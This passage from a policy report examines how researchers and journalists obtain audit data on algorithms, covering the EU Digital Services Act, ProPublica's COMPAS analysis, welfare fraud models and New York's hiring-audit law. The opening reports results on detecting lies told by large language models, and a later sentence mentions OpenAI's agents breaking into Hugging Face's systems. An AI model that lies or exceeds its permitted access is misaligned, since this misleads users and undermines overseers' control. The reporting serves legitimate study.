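Detecting lies by large language models fell in between. The researchers scored detectors from 0.5 (guesswork) to 1 (perfect). On average, detectors scored 0.90 with 3,000 examples and no internal access, and 0.92 with 100 examples and access to one internal layer. With 3,000 examples and one layer, they scored 0.98, and further layers added almost nothing. But detectors with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie they had not been trained on, so a high score in one test could give false confidence.

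The three tasks are too few to support a general rule, and two of them used tiny models, but they suggest that researchers should ask for the access their question requires. To check the employer's impact ratio, a researcher needs many applicant records and would gain little from the tool's code. A researcher who suspects the employer of doctoring those records would need to see how the tool produced its scores.

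### Europe's legal route to platform data

Companies can withdraw data that they share voluntarily. Boutopoulou (2026) recounts in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that Twitter, now X, ended free access for academic researchers in 2023, and that Meta closed its transparency tool CrowdTangle the following year. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act instead gives researchers a legal right to data.

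The article covers platforms and search engines that reach at least 45 million people in the EU, about 10% of the population. According to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission, the EU's executive, added ChatGPT to the list of covered services as a search engine in August 2026. The article therefore now covers at least one service from a frontier developer.

There are two ways to get data, which Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* explains. (Coimisiún na Meán is Ireland's media regulator.) For data that is already publicly accessible, such as public posts, researchers apply directly to the platform. For anything else they must become vetted researchers, which means showing that they:

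- belong to a research organisation
- are independent of commercial interests
- have disclosed who funds the project
- can keep the data secure and confidential
- need the data they request, for the period they request it
- will study systemic risks in the EU, such as illegal content or threats to elections, or the measures against them
- will publish their results free of charge

They don't have to live in the EU. Approval covers one project, so a researcher can't use it to browse a platform's files.

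The Act provided for access to this non-public data but left the procedure to a supplementary law, called a delegated act. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) took effect on 29 October 2025 and allowed researchers to start applying. It created an online portal for applications and required each platform to publish a catalogue of data that researchers can request. The catalogue doesn't have to be complete, and researchers can request data it leaves out.

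An application then goes through these steps:

1. The researcher applies to the national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, in the platform's home country or their own. The home country's coordinator makes the decision in either case.
2. Within 80 working days, the coordinator either sends the platform a formal request for the data or tells the researcher why it won't. It can take longer if it gives reasons.
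3. The request sets the dates and terms of access. The researcher may receive a copy of the data or have to analyse it in a secure environment.
4. The platform can ask for changes if it doesn't have the data or if sharing the data would create significant vulnerabilities. The coordinator must consider how serious the alleged harm is and whether the access terms already prevent it.
5. If the platform disagrees with the coordinator's answer, it can propose mediation at its own expense. Mediation can last up to 40 working days, the coordinator may decline to take part, and the platform can go to court at any point.

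Researchers can request quite revealing material. The delegated act's examples include records of what individual users saw, data used to personalise recommendations, results of experiments on new features, and logs of changes to content moderation systems. Under the act, commercial considerations do not justify an automatic refusal, though they can justify stricter terms of access.

### Enforcement and the first year

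The Commission has enforced the duty to share public data more visibly than the newer duty to share non-public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaking the Act (Marsh and Seiling, 2026, *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*). One breach was that X's eligibility rules restricted researchers' access to public data, according to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*. The decision became the subject of a political dispute in January, when the Republican-led US House Judiciary Committee published a partly redacted copy and called it a secret censorship decision.

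Researchers can also enforce this duty themselves. Tech Policy Press' *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* describes a case that Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit, brought against X. The court confirmed that researchers have a personal right to public data and can sue where they are based. The ruling helps researchers who can't afford a lawsuit in Ireland, where most of the large platforms have their EU base.

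The route to non-public data has been much slower. Coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). At about the same time, a Commission official said that no researcher had yet obtained access, Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*. By mid-September, coordinators had still approved no applications, the social scientist Katrin Weller told a conference, according to Bruns (2026) in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*. She also described the platforms' data catalogues as superficial.

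In *If at first you don't succeed* (2026), legal scholar Catalina Goanta and computer scientist Anda Iamnitchi describe one of the early rejections. On the day the portal opened, their team applied through the Dutch regulator for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. The Irish regulator rejected the application in February 2026. They say it failed on five of seven counts, including independence from commercial interests, data security and the justification for the data and time frames. The team members worked full time at universities but failed to prove that they were vetted researchers, because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority.

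Goanta and Iamnitchi accept part of the blame. They applied before the regulators published detailed guidance, and they treated the form like a grant application when it was a request for a legal decision that a platform could challenge in court. But two of the team had taken part in a pilot project on Article 40, so most applicants would have known less than they did. The Act does make companies justify restrictions on access, as Zaccour and colleagues expected before the procedure began, but only after the researcher has met a heavy burden of proof.

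### From platform data to audit files

Article 40 entitles vetted researchers to a platform's data, but not specifically to the samples, test results and notes behind an audit. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) notes that platforms must publish the reports of their yearly audits. That requirement does not cover those samples, test results or notes.

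Researchers might already be able to get some of this material. The delegated act directs platforms to update their data catalogues in response to audits, and test results held by a platform arguably count as data. But the law never defines "data". According to the summary of Annabell (2026) in *Regulating a floating signifier*, platforms interpret the word narrowly, to mean aggregated and anonymised datasets they have prepared in advance. An auditor's interview notes would not fit that interpretation well. The audit firm also holds many of the working papers, but Article 40 puts the duty to provide access on the platform.

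Extending the route to audit files would take at least four changes:

- The law would list the full report, test plans, samples and results as material that researchers can request.
- Auditors would have to keep their working papers for a fixed period and hand them over when a coordinator asks.
- Checking an audit would count as a valid research purpose. The present purposes probably cover an audit of how a platform handles systemic risks, but the yearly audits cover the platform's other duties too.
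- Each published report would include an index of the files behind it, so that researchers knew what to request.

The EU has an opportunity to make these changes. Scott (2026) reports in *EU's Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise* that on 4 December 2026 the Commission gave the public six weeks to comment on how the Act is working, including the role of outside groups in enforcement. But even a generous revision would not cover the invented employer, because the Act covers online services. Hiring tools and welfare systems would need their own law, with a regulator to vet researchers and settle disputes.

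### Which conditions are worth keeping?

Funding disclosure is the easiest condition to defend because it takes researchers little effort and helps readers spot conflicts of interest. Independence from commercial interests is also a reasonable condition, since a consultant could use one company's audit file to sell advice to another. A regulator should accept a signed declaration unless it has reason to doubt it.

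The rule limiting researchers to the data they need protects privacy, but *Access Denied* shows through simulations that a coordinator who removes a few columns or shortens the sample could change the finding without knowing it. As one safeguard, the platform could calculate the main figures on both the complete and the reduced data, and the missing material could be restored if the results differ.

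Secure environments are a good way to protect privacy and trade secrets, provided that somebody independent runs them. The European Commission's delegated act lets the platform run the environment itself and requires the operator to log who uses it. A platform that does so might learn what a researcher suspected months before publication. The act does limit the platform's control by requiring that researchers have enough computing power and by barring the platform from restricting standard analytical tools unless the coordinator's request says so.

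Review before publication is the greatest threat to independence. The delegated act doesn't give platforms a right to approve a paper, but the terms of access can include a non-disclosure agreement. Some companies have kept much more control outside the EU procedure. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* reports that when three outside researchers investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. Almost any new finding is non-public until somebody publishes it, so a company with that power could remove the findings themselves. It would be safer to let the company point out personal data and trade secrets by a fixed deadline, and have the regulator decide what to remove.

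Confidentiality also makes it harder to check the researchers' work. Goanta and Iamnitchi expect contracts to stop vetted researchers from sharing data with anyone outside the team, so a peer reviewer couldn't rerun the analysis. A regulator could reduce this problem by letting reviewers use the same secure environment under the same terms.

Even with good rules, the process favours people at well-resourced institutions. Goanta and Iamnitchi advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start, but very few researchers have access to all of them. *Research opportunities and challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* recommends simpler procedures and public funding for independent research infrastructure. It also warns about "independence by permission", in which researchers are free to reach their own conclusions but depend on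 a company to let them do the work. A legal right to access is an improvement because a regulator decides instead of the company, but researchers still need permission.

The affiliation rule excludes more people than any other condition. It is reasonable to want an institution that the regulator can hold responsible if data leaks. But the rule shuts out independent researchers and campaign groups whose main purpose isn't research. It also shuts out newsrooms, even when their reporters do the same statistical work as academics, as ProPublica's did with COMPAS.

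## Do journalists have a claim to detailed findings?

The EU could let newsrooms into its vetted researcher scheme by dropping the affiliation rule, but the confidentiality terms would still suit journalists badly. An inspector general can act on a confidential file, and a researcher can publish an analysis without the underlying records. A journalist who promises confidentiality may learn that a tool is faulty and be unable to report it. If an employee later leaked the same fact, the company could claim that it came from the confidential file, so the journalist might be worse off than before. A short embargo causes less trouble because it only delays the story.

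Somebody would also have to decide who counts as a journalist. If the audited agency kept the list of approved journalists, it could leave off its critics, and reporters who wanted to stay on the list would have a reason to criticize the agency less. An independent body would be safer but would still have to define "journalist". Limiting the term to newspaper employees would exclude freelancers, and probably Civio, a small Spanish non-profit that investigates the government and sometimes sues it.

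The European Court of Human Rights considers what applicants do instead of who employs them. The Spanish Supreme Court (2025), in a judgment about Civio, sets out the European court's four conditions from a 2016 case against Hungary. The applicant must want the information to inform public debate or scrutinise those in power, the information must be of public interest, the applicant must act as a watchdog, and the information must already be available. Journalists meet the third condition, as do campaign groups, academics, bloggers and influencers. The American consumer group Consumer Reports takes a similarly broad view of who can audit an algorithm in the public interest, and includes concerned citizens.

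Spanish law allows even wider access, since anyone can request public information without giving a reason. Under such a law, nobody has to decide who counts as a journalist, but journalists get only what the authority would have to give anyone else.

### Getting findings without special permission

Under a typical freedom of information law, anyone can ask a public body for records it holds, and the body must release them unless an exemption applies. If it refuses, the requester can usually appeal to a regulator or a court.

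These laws rarely reach private companies. A journalist could request a welfare office's audit of its fraud tool, but not the hypothetical employer's audit of its hiring tool. Even when an agency holds a company's audit, an exemption may cover it. US agencies can withhold confidential commercial information without showing that its release would cause harm, and Illinois's law on frontier developers includes exemptions.

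Public bodies also fail to comply with transparency rulings. Civio documented 324 such cases in Spain's central government between 2015 and March 2025, and another 942 at regional and local level. A requester who wins on appeal may therefore still have to go to court, which takes money and years.

For information from inside private companies, journalists depend mostly on leaks and voluntary release. Frances Haugen's disclosures about Facebook show how much a leak can reveal, but the source chooses the documents and may lose their career for leaking them. A company that releases an audit voluntarily also chooses what to show. Journalists can instead test a product from outside, as the *Wall Street Journal* did with TikTok, though Consumer Reports warned in 2022 that American laws on hacking, contracts and copyright deter even good-faith tests.

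### The COMPAS dispute

ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS is ten years old, but few newsrooms have had their statistics checked so thoroughly since. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) covered more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. ProPublica had their scores and criminal records but not the formula. According to its article *Machine Bias*, the developer, Northpointe, described the basics of the formula shortly before publication but said the specific calculations were proprietary.

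The main figures for people the tool scored for general reoffending were these:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Of those who did not reoffend, share rated medium or high risk | 45% | 23% |
| Of those who reoffended, share rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Of those rated medium or high risk, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica's accusation of bias rests on the top two rows. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have received a worrying score. Northpointe (now Equivant) relied on the bottom row, where the two groups look similar. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* reanalysed the same data and objected that ProPublica had ignored base rates, the share of each group that reoffends. Different base rates also produced the unequal errors in the earlier example of "strong" and "weak" job applicants.

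Both sides could cite correct figures from the same records. If ProPublica had published only its story, Northpointe could have denied the result, and readers would have had to choose whom to believe.

Publication also exposed a mistake. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had applied a two-year cut-off to people who did not reoffend but not to people who did, so its main file contained too many reoffenders. Barenstein's correction lowered the reoffending rate in the file from 45.1% to 36.2%. The mistake distorted figures like those in the bottom row of the table but hardly changed the error rates on which ProPublica had based its argument.

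ProPublica put the data and code in *Data and analysis for 'Machine Bias'* online for anyone to download. This allowed many academics to use the data to test their own ideas about fairness in the three years between the story and the correction.

### An accidental disclosure in Rotterdam

The later European investigations obtained more information about how the systems worked. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports (2023) used freedom of information laws and the courts to seek the technical details of welfare fraud models. Its reporters contacted dozens of cities, and only Rotterdam gave them nearly everything they wanted.

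From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model built with the consultancy Accenture to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their supposed risk of fraud. The model used 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, sex, language skills and caseworkers' comments on appearance. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people each year. Investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes during some home visits.

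In *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, Braun, Constantaras and colleagues describe how they obtained the material over nearly two years. The city first sent the source code, the list of variables, its own evaluations of the model and a handbook for its data scientists. After months of sometimes contentious negotiation, it also sent the model. It refused to release the training data (the records from which the model had learned) and sent charts of each variable instead. The reporters found the real records in the code behind the charts, and the city later confirmed that it had released them by accident.

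Feathers (2023) writes in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that most municipalities are much less forthcoming than Rotterdam, so Rotterdam's openness is a poor guide to what a reporter can expect from a request.

With the model and the records, the reporters could run an experiment. They made two copies of the data, changed everyone in one copy to a man and everyone in the other to a woman, left everything else unchanged and compared the scores. The model was 1.25 times as likely to flag the women as the men. The reporters then tested language skill, which can stand in for ethnicity, by giving everyone poor Dutch in one copy and good Dutch in the other. The model was 2.2 times as likely to flag the people with poor Dutch.

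The internal documents included Rotterdam's own evaluation, which found that the model was only 50% better than random selection at predicting fraud. The model's code contained a script to test whether it singled out particular groups, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it. Yet according to the reporters' article on the Pulitzer Center's website, Accenture had promised "unbiased citizen outcomes" and a city alderman had told the Dutch public broadcaster VPRO that there was no bias in the algorithm's input or output.

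The reporters did not have the results of individual past investigations, so they could show that the model flagged women more often, but not whether it flagged innocent women more often than innocent men. Their records were also unrepresentative. About half the people in them had broken a rule, compared with about 21% in a random sample, and only 52 were under 27, whereas a representative file would have had about 880.

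The public learned a great deal from the investigation about a model that Rotterdam had already suspended in 2021. According to the story Lighthouse Reports published with *WIRED*, as carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, the suspension followed criticism from government-backed external auditors, who found that citizens couldn't tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some of its data risked biased results. Rotterdam accepted the reporters' overall findings and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions, but it declined to share details of the replacement it was developing.

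### Sweden, Amsterdam and Britain

Sweden's social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, refused to give access to its fraud model, but Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* obtained aggregate outcomes of investigations into a sample of flagged people, broken down by characteristics such as sex and income. Amnesty International explains that this was possible only because an official inspectorate had already requested the same data. Freedom of information laws work best for records that already exist, and an inspector's request can lead an agency to create records that journalists can then obtain.

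The Swedish data was less detailed than Rotterdam's, but it included the outcomes that the Rotterdam reporters lacked. Lighthouse Reports found that the model selected too many women, migrants, people on low incomes and people without a degree. It was also more likely to flag members of these groups who had done nothing wrong. The reporters reached this stronger conclusion without access to the model, its code or individual files. This fits Zaccour and colleagues' finding that group totals are the most reliable data for measuring a gap between groups.

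The story appeared in November 2024. Sweden's data protection authority took up the case in June 2025, and the welfare agency then suspended the model, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. This is the clearest example here of reporting that led to change, though the change also required a regulator.

Amsterdam cooperated with reporters from Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*, who published their story in June 2025. The city had tried to build a fair model for checking welfare applications. It found that an early version wrongly flagged migrants too often, and adjusted the training data to compensate. In a live trial, the adjusted model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often instead. The city ended the project in 2023. Other cities could learn from the story that a model adjusted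 to remove one bias can show another in live use. They would not have learned this from an announcement that Amsterdam had cancelled a pilot.

The British case comes closest to this report's question, because it concerned an existing audit result. In February 2024 the Department for Work and Pensions analysed the fairness of software that selects which claims for advance benefit payments should be investigated. It found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. That summer the department said publicly that the system raised no immediate concerns of discrimination, partly because a human made the final decision. The department released the analysis under freedom of information law to the Public Law Project, a legal charity, and the *Guardian* reported it in December 2024.

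A disparity in who gets investigated doesn't prove unlawful discrimination, and the department may have had a reasonable explanation. But readers could not weigh that explanation with only the reassuring statement. The analysis also showed that the department had not tested for bias by race, sex or religion.

### BOSCO and the right to source code

In Spain, software called BOSCO decides who gets a discount on electricity. The government made existing recipients apply again by the end of 2018, under stricter rules. About 1.5 million people were approved, compared with 2.4 million before and an estimated 4.5 million who met the criteria, according to *The social value of the freedom to study source code in the Spanish Court* (2026), by the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), which campaigns for public access to code. The stricter rules could explain some of the drop, but rejected applicants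 were also complaining to Civio. One was a retired widow whom the software had turned down automatically, although she was entitled to the discount whatever her income.

Civio (2025) recounts that it asked the ministry for BOSCO's code in 2018 and got no reply. In February 2019, Spain's transparency council granted access to the technical documentation and test results but not the code, which it considered protected by intellectual property rules. Civio reported that year that BOSCO contained significant errors. It still wanted the code to check for more errors, but lost in court in 2021 and again in 2024.

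The government based its security argument on two expert opinions. In one, the ministry's side said intruders might mine cryptocurrency on the ministry's computers or access applicants' data. In the other, the national cryptology centre said revealing source code makes any program's weaknesses more serious.

In September 2025 the Spanish Supreme Court ruled for Civio. In response to the second opinion, it reasoned that if the danger applies to all software, accepting that argument would mean nobody could ever see any public code. It also found that the code contained no personal data, and that intellectual property mattered much less when the state had written a program to carry out a public duty.

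The judges gave weight to how BOSCO works. An electricity company uses it to find out whether an applicant qualifies, but it gives no reasons for a rejection, so the applicant has little to appeal against. A single error can also affect thousands of people. The government had offered an explanation of what the program was supposed to do, but the court held that only the code would show whether it did so. The court added that no independent authority was checking such programs. A country with such an authority might be able to justify giving the public less information.

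In its ruling, the court suggested precautions against the remaining risk to intellectual property, such as a ban on distributing the code without permission or a duty of confidentiality about the information, but it didn't impose them in its order. A ban on distributing the code would still let Civio describe an error in plain language, but it might prevent Civio from printing the faulty lines as proof. A broad duty of confidentiality could stop Civio from reporting the error at all.

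Civio won, but at the end of 2025 it was still waiting for the code. Vink (2026) reports in *Hidden automated decisions for social services* that by August 2026 the group was preparing requests for algorithms used in social security and public employment services, and planned to record which public bodies were defying the ruling. Civio publishes what it has, and its *Towards transparency of automated decisions* lists the ministry's functional analysis of BOSCO among the documents online.

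The precedent is binding only in Spain. FSFE notes that a 2016 French law treats source code as a government document, though French courts have sometimes blocked access. It also notes that a Dutch case over the code of a parliamentary video app ended in a refusal.

### Will journalists misread the statistics?

Journalists will sometimes misread detailed findings. ProPublica had specialist data reporters and still made a mistake in building its main file. A reporter on a deadline, with an impact ratio and no statistician, could easily do worse. In the invented hiring example, a reporter might write that the tool rejects women "because they are women" when the bookkeeping certificate explains the whole gap.

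But secrecy wouldn't have prevented ProPublica's error, since ProPublica worked from court and jail records that were available anyway. Barenstein was able to find the error because ProPublica published its data. The later teams also sought outside review before publication. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* names eight experts who reviewed parts of the method or results. Braun and colleagues had outside reviewers too, and they listed the limits of their data at length.

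Audited bodies aren't reliably better than journalists at interpreting their own figures, or at least at describing them. Rotterdam's alderman denied any bias in a model that nobody had tested for bias. The risk of error is a good reason to release the counts, the method and the auditor's caveats with the headline number, so that reporters have less to guess and other people can check the story. It also gives journalists a duty to publish their own workings, because most readers will see only the article, and a correction in an academic paper three years later won't reach many of them.

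### Will they tell selective stories?

It is harder to answer the objection that a journalist looks for a story, while an auditor has to apply the same criteria to everything in scope. The most striking figure from Rotterdam was that a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged as a single Dutch man. Braun and colleagues built these profiles from characteristics they already knew raised or lowered the score. The comparison is accurate, but it describes two extremes, and the 1.25 for women in general gives a better idea of how much sex alone mattered. The team explained how they chose the profiles and put results for all 315 variables online, so a careful reader can see what they selected.

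Focusing on the cities that disclose most may do more damage. Rotterdam released more than any other city and became the international example of a bad welfare algorithm, while cities that refused avoided the attention. An official elsewhere could reasonably conclude that refusing is safer. Amsterdam later cooperated, which is some evidence that officials aren't deterred, but it had already abandoned its model and could present itself as having tried hard.

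If every agency had to release the same figures on the same date, reporters could compare the agencies, and the most open one would no longer be the easiest target. Giving journalists less information would not help, because the few agencies that still cooperated would stand out even more.

### Could people in the data come to harm?

ProPublica's release of personal data is more concerning. Its files contain the names, criminal histories and risk scores of people in Broward County. Florida's records law had already made this information available on request, but a file that anyone can download exposes them more, and it stays online long after someone has served a sentence. Researchers could have checked most of ProPublica's analysis without the names.

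In Rotterdam, the reporters limited the damage from the city's mistake. The records had no names, phone numbers or postcodes, but a neighbour could still recognise someone from a row with hundreds of facts about their health, relationships and home. The reporters moved the file to secure storage, restricted access and took legal advice. Although the city asked them to delete the file, they decided to keep it for the analysis, relying on exemptions for journalism in European data protection law, and to delete it after publication.

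They seem to have acted responsibly, but nobody had approved their safeguards in advance, and another newsroom might have been careless. Deletion also means that outsiders can no longer rerun the analysis on the real records, as they could with COMPAS. A researcher in a secure environment can protect people's privacy and leave the data in place for the next person to check.

Journalists often don't need such records. The Swedish totals showed wrongful suspicion by group, the British document was an analysis rather than a database, and the BOSCO code contained no personal details. When a story needs a human example, reporters can find people willing to talk. In Rotterdam, they interviewed more than a dozen people who had been through fraud investigations.

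### What journalists can claim

Journalists have the same strong claim to detailed findings about public agencies as any other member of the public. That claim covers the redacted report, provided the redactions are narrow and someone independent can review them. The redacted report should include the figures for each reasonably large group, the counts behind them, the method and the auditor's reservations. If the employer in the invented example had been a public agency, a reporter would get the 0.63 ratio for office jobs and a note that 100 women were missing.

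| Material | Audit of a public agency's system | Audit of a private company's system |
|---|---|---|
| Group figures, counts and method | As of right, on request | Only if the company or a law makes them public |
| The rest of the full report | As of right, minus justified redactions | Only if the company or a law makes it public |
| Source code | Sometimes, where the state owns it and it decides people's entitlements | No |
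| Individual records | No, except with the person's consent | No, except with the person's consent |

Some working papers, such as test results, also belong on the agency side of this table. Spain's transparency council released BOSCO's test results in 2019 without apparent difficulty, and test results that contain no personal data or usable attack instructions are no more dangerous than the report that relies on them. Auditors' early drafts don't belong there, for the reasons of candour already given.

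A right to obtain findings on request also needs an enforceable deadline. Civio's seven years in court set a worthwhile precedent, but a family wrongly refused a discount in 2018 needed the error found that winter. An agency would do better to publish the redacted report as soon as the audit is finished, so that journalists need to request only what the agency cut.

The case for giving journalists a special right to private companies' detailed audit results is weak. Reporters can't accept the conditions that make it safe to show trade secrets or applicants' files to researchers, and without those conditions, giving the material to one newsroom is close to giving it to everyone. A reporter who wants the hypothetical employer's 0.63 figure therefore needs a leak, a cooperative employer or a law that requires every employer to publish its figure.

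## What have laws that require published audits achieved?

New York City has required employers to publish audits since July 2023, and the largest online platforms have published audits under the European Union's Digital Services Act since 2024. Researchers have collected and checked the reports in both places. New York's law has produced few reports, and nobody can say how many are missing. The European law has produced a report for nearly every platform it covers, but readers can learn more from these reports about a platform's procedures than about the harm its systems do.

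### What New York employers have to publish

*Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that scores or sorts people for a job or promotion. Mayuga (2025), then head of the city department that enforces the law, told the city council that employers may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the results on their website and tell applicants that they use the tool.

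The audit is narrow. The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects or, if the tool gives scores, the share that scores above the median. The groups are defined by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by the two combined. The auditor then uses these shares to calculate impact ratios. The law doesn't cover age or disability, and it sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law.

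The employer has to publish only the summary, which gives the rates, the ratios and the number of applicants whose sex or race the auditor didn't know. The summary can leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The employer can keep the full report and the applicant records private, and the city has no central collection of audits. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) adds that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

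An auditor may also pool data from different jobs. The hypothetical employer could therefore publish its overall ratio of 0.86 without disclosing the ratio of 0.63 for office jobs.

Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could use the same software, and the law might cover only one because of how each describes its hiring process.

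### The search of 391 employers

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested what a determined job seeker could find. They drew a random sample of 391 employers from a list made up mostly of firms that had hired Cornell University graduates or ranked among the top providers of internships, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell students searched the employers' websites and their LinkedIn and Indeed pages, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked all the students' findings.

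The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%). Only 11 employers had published both. Among the 267 employers with a vacancy in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

The study can't show whether the 95% of employers with no published audit broke the law. Some may not use a hiring tool, or may have decided that their tool falls outside the law's definition. Others may never have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have an audit that they have hidden or posted somewhere obscure. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer had anything to publish. The 18 reports would be an excellent result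 if only 20 of the 391 employers used tools that the law covers, but a very poor one if 200 did.

The researchers also worked with Consumer Reports to email the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The replies also revealed two audit reports that the students had missed. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but avoided them for jobs in New York to comply with the law.

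There is some evidence that employers withhold bad results. Several auditors told researchers in a companion study that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Before the students began their search, one employer had taken down a report with impact ratios below 0.8 for two groups. Of the 386 ratios that remained public, only nine were below 0.8, although auditors said in interviews that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. We would expect this if employers published mainly their good results, but Wright and colleagues caution that it doesn't prove they did.

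An employer could have a rational motive for not publishing an audit. The city can fine it up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single violation. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a low published ratio would help the plaintiff, although the Justice Department's June opinion has reduced the federal risk.

### What 116 published audits left out

For *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a team from the American Civil Liberties Union and several universities spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job. The reports covered about 2% of the 500 largest US companies.

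In 53% of these audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is consistent with finding nine low ratios in 386, because Wright and colleagues' 13 distinct reports contained about 30 ratios each, and a single low ratio is enough to put an audit in the 53%. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, so a summary with only the overall figures for men and women would have missed them.

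The larger problem is missing data. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. To work out how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues assumed, for one group at a time, that all the unidentified applicants belonged to it and that the tool had either rejected them all or selected them all.

Suppose the invented employer had another 200 applicants whose sex it never recorded, and they might all be women. The impact ratio would then be 0.72 if the tool rejected them all (430 of 1,200 women selected, or 36%) and 1.05 if it selected them all. The published ratio of 0.86 is therefore consistent with a tool that fails the four-fifths test or one that favours women.

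By this method, 70% of the published ratios could actually be below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they instead assumed that the unidentified applicants had the same mix of sex and race as the rest, the figure fell to 28%, which is still high.

Even a complete audit may include few or none of the employer's own applicants, because the law lets an auditor combine data from several employers that use the same tool. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on HireVue tools contained some identical results, apparently from the same analysis, with no explanation. If there isn't enough real data, the auditor may use test data. At least one auditor generated applicants' scores at random, which can't show how the tool treats applicants.

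The measure for scoring tools is also poorly suited to its purpose. It compares the share of each group that scores above the median, but employers rarely use the median as their cut-off. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each are above the median. The published ratio is 1.0, which means the two rates are equal. But if the employer interviews only the top ten and nine of them are men, the interview rate for women is 0.11 times the rate for men.

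Comparing audits from one year to the next is also difficult, because some employers overwrote the old audit by posting the new one at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues could find 2024 follow-ups to only 13 of 25 reports from 2023.

### The State Comptroller checks the city's work

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints to find offenders, and Hoodline (2026) reports that it received only two about hiring tools in that time. Other applicants may have tried to complain but failed to get through. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75% never reached the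 department.

The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. According to DLA Piper, a law firm that advises employers, the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Because the department already had the documents, the city missed these problems more through careless reading than through a lack of information.

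The department accepted most of the recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, ask employers to demonstrate their tools. According to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the department now has a bigger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Levine has stressed enforcement of existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

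The city council has also passed *Local Law 25 of 2026*, which requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. A bill introduced in May, *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026), would create an office of AI oversight inside the department, with an online portal for complaints. Better complaint handling should help applicants who already suspect a problem, but none of these measures makes employers publish more or stops them from deciding for themselves that the audit law doesn't cover them.

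Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published in 2025. But the law has created a market for auditors and made some figures public, and at least one company says it does not use the tools the law covers when hiring in New York. The published audits cannot show whether the law has reduced discrimination. Even if employers stopped using the tools, the people who made the decisions instead might be more biased.

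### Europe's yearly platform audits

Companies have much less room to exempt themselves under the Digital Services Act, because the European Commission decides which platforms and search engines are large enough to require audits and publishes the list. Under Article 37, each listed company hires and pays the auditor for its yearly compliance audit. Under the EU's detailed rules, which Lexaris reproduces, the auditor should provide "reasonable" assurance, which means being highly but not absolutely confident that it has missed no errors or omissions.

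For each duty, the auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. A platform that gets anything less than a positive report has a month to explain how it will follow the recommendations or justify doing something else. The frontier developers in the Belfer Center's study, by contrast, did not have to answer their critics.

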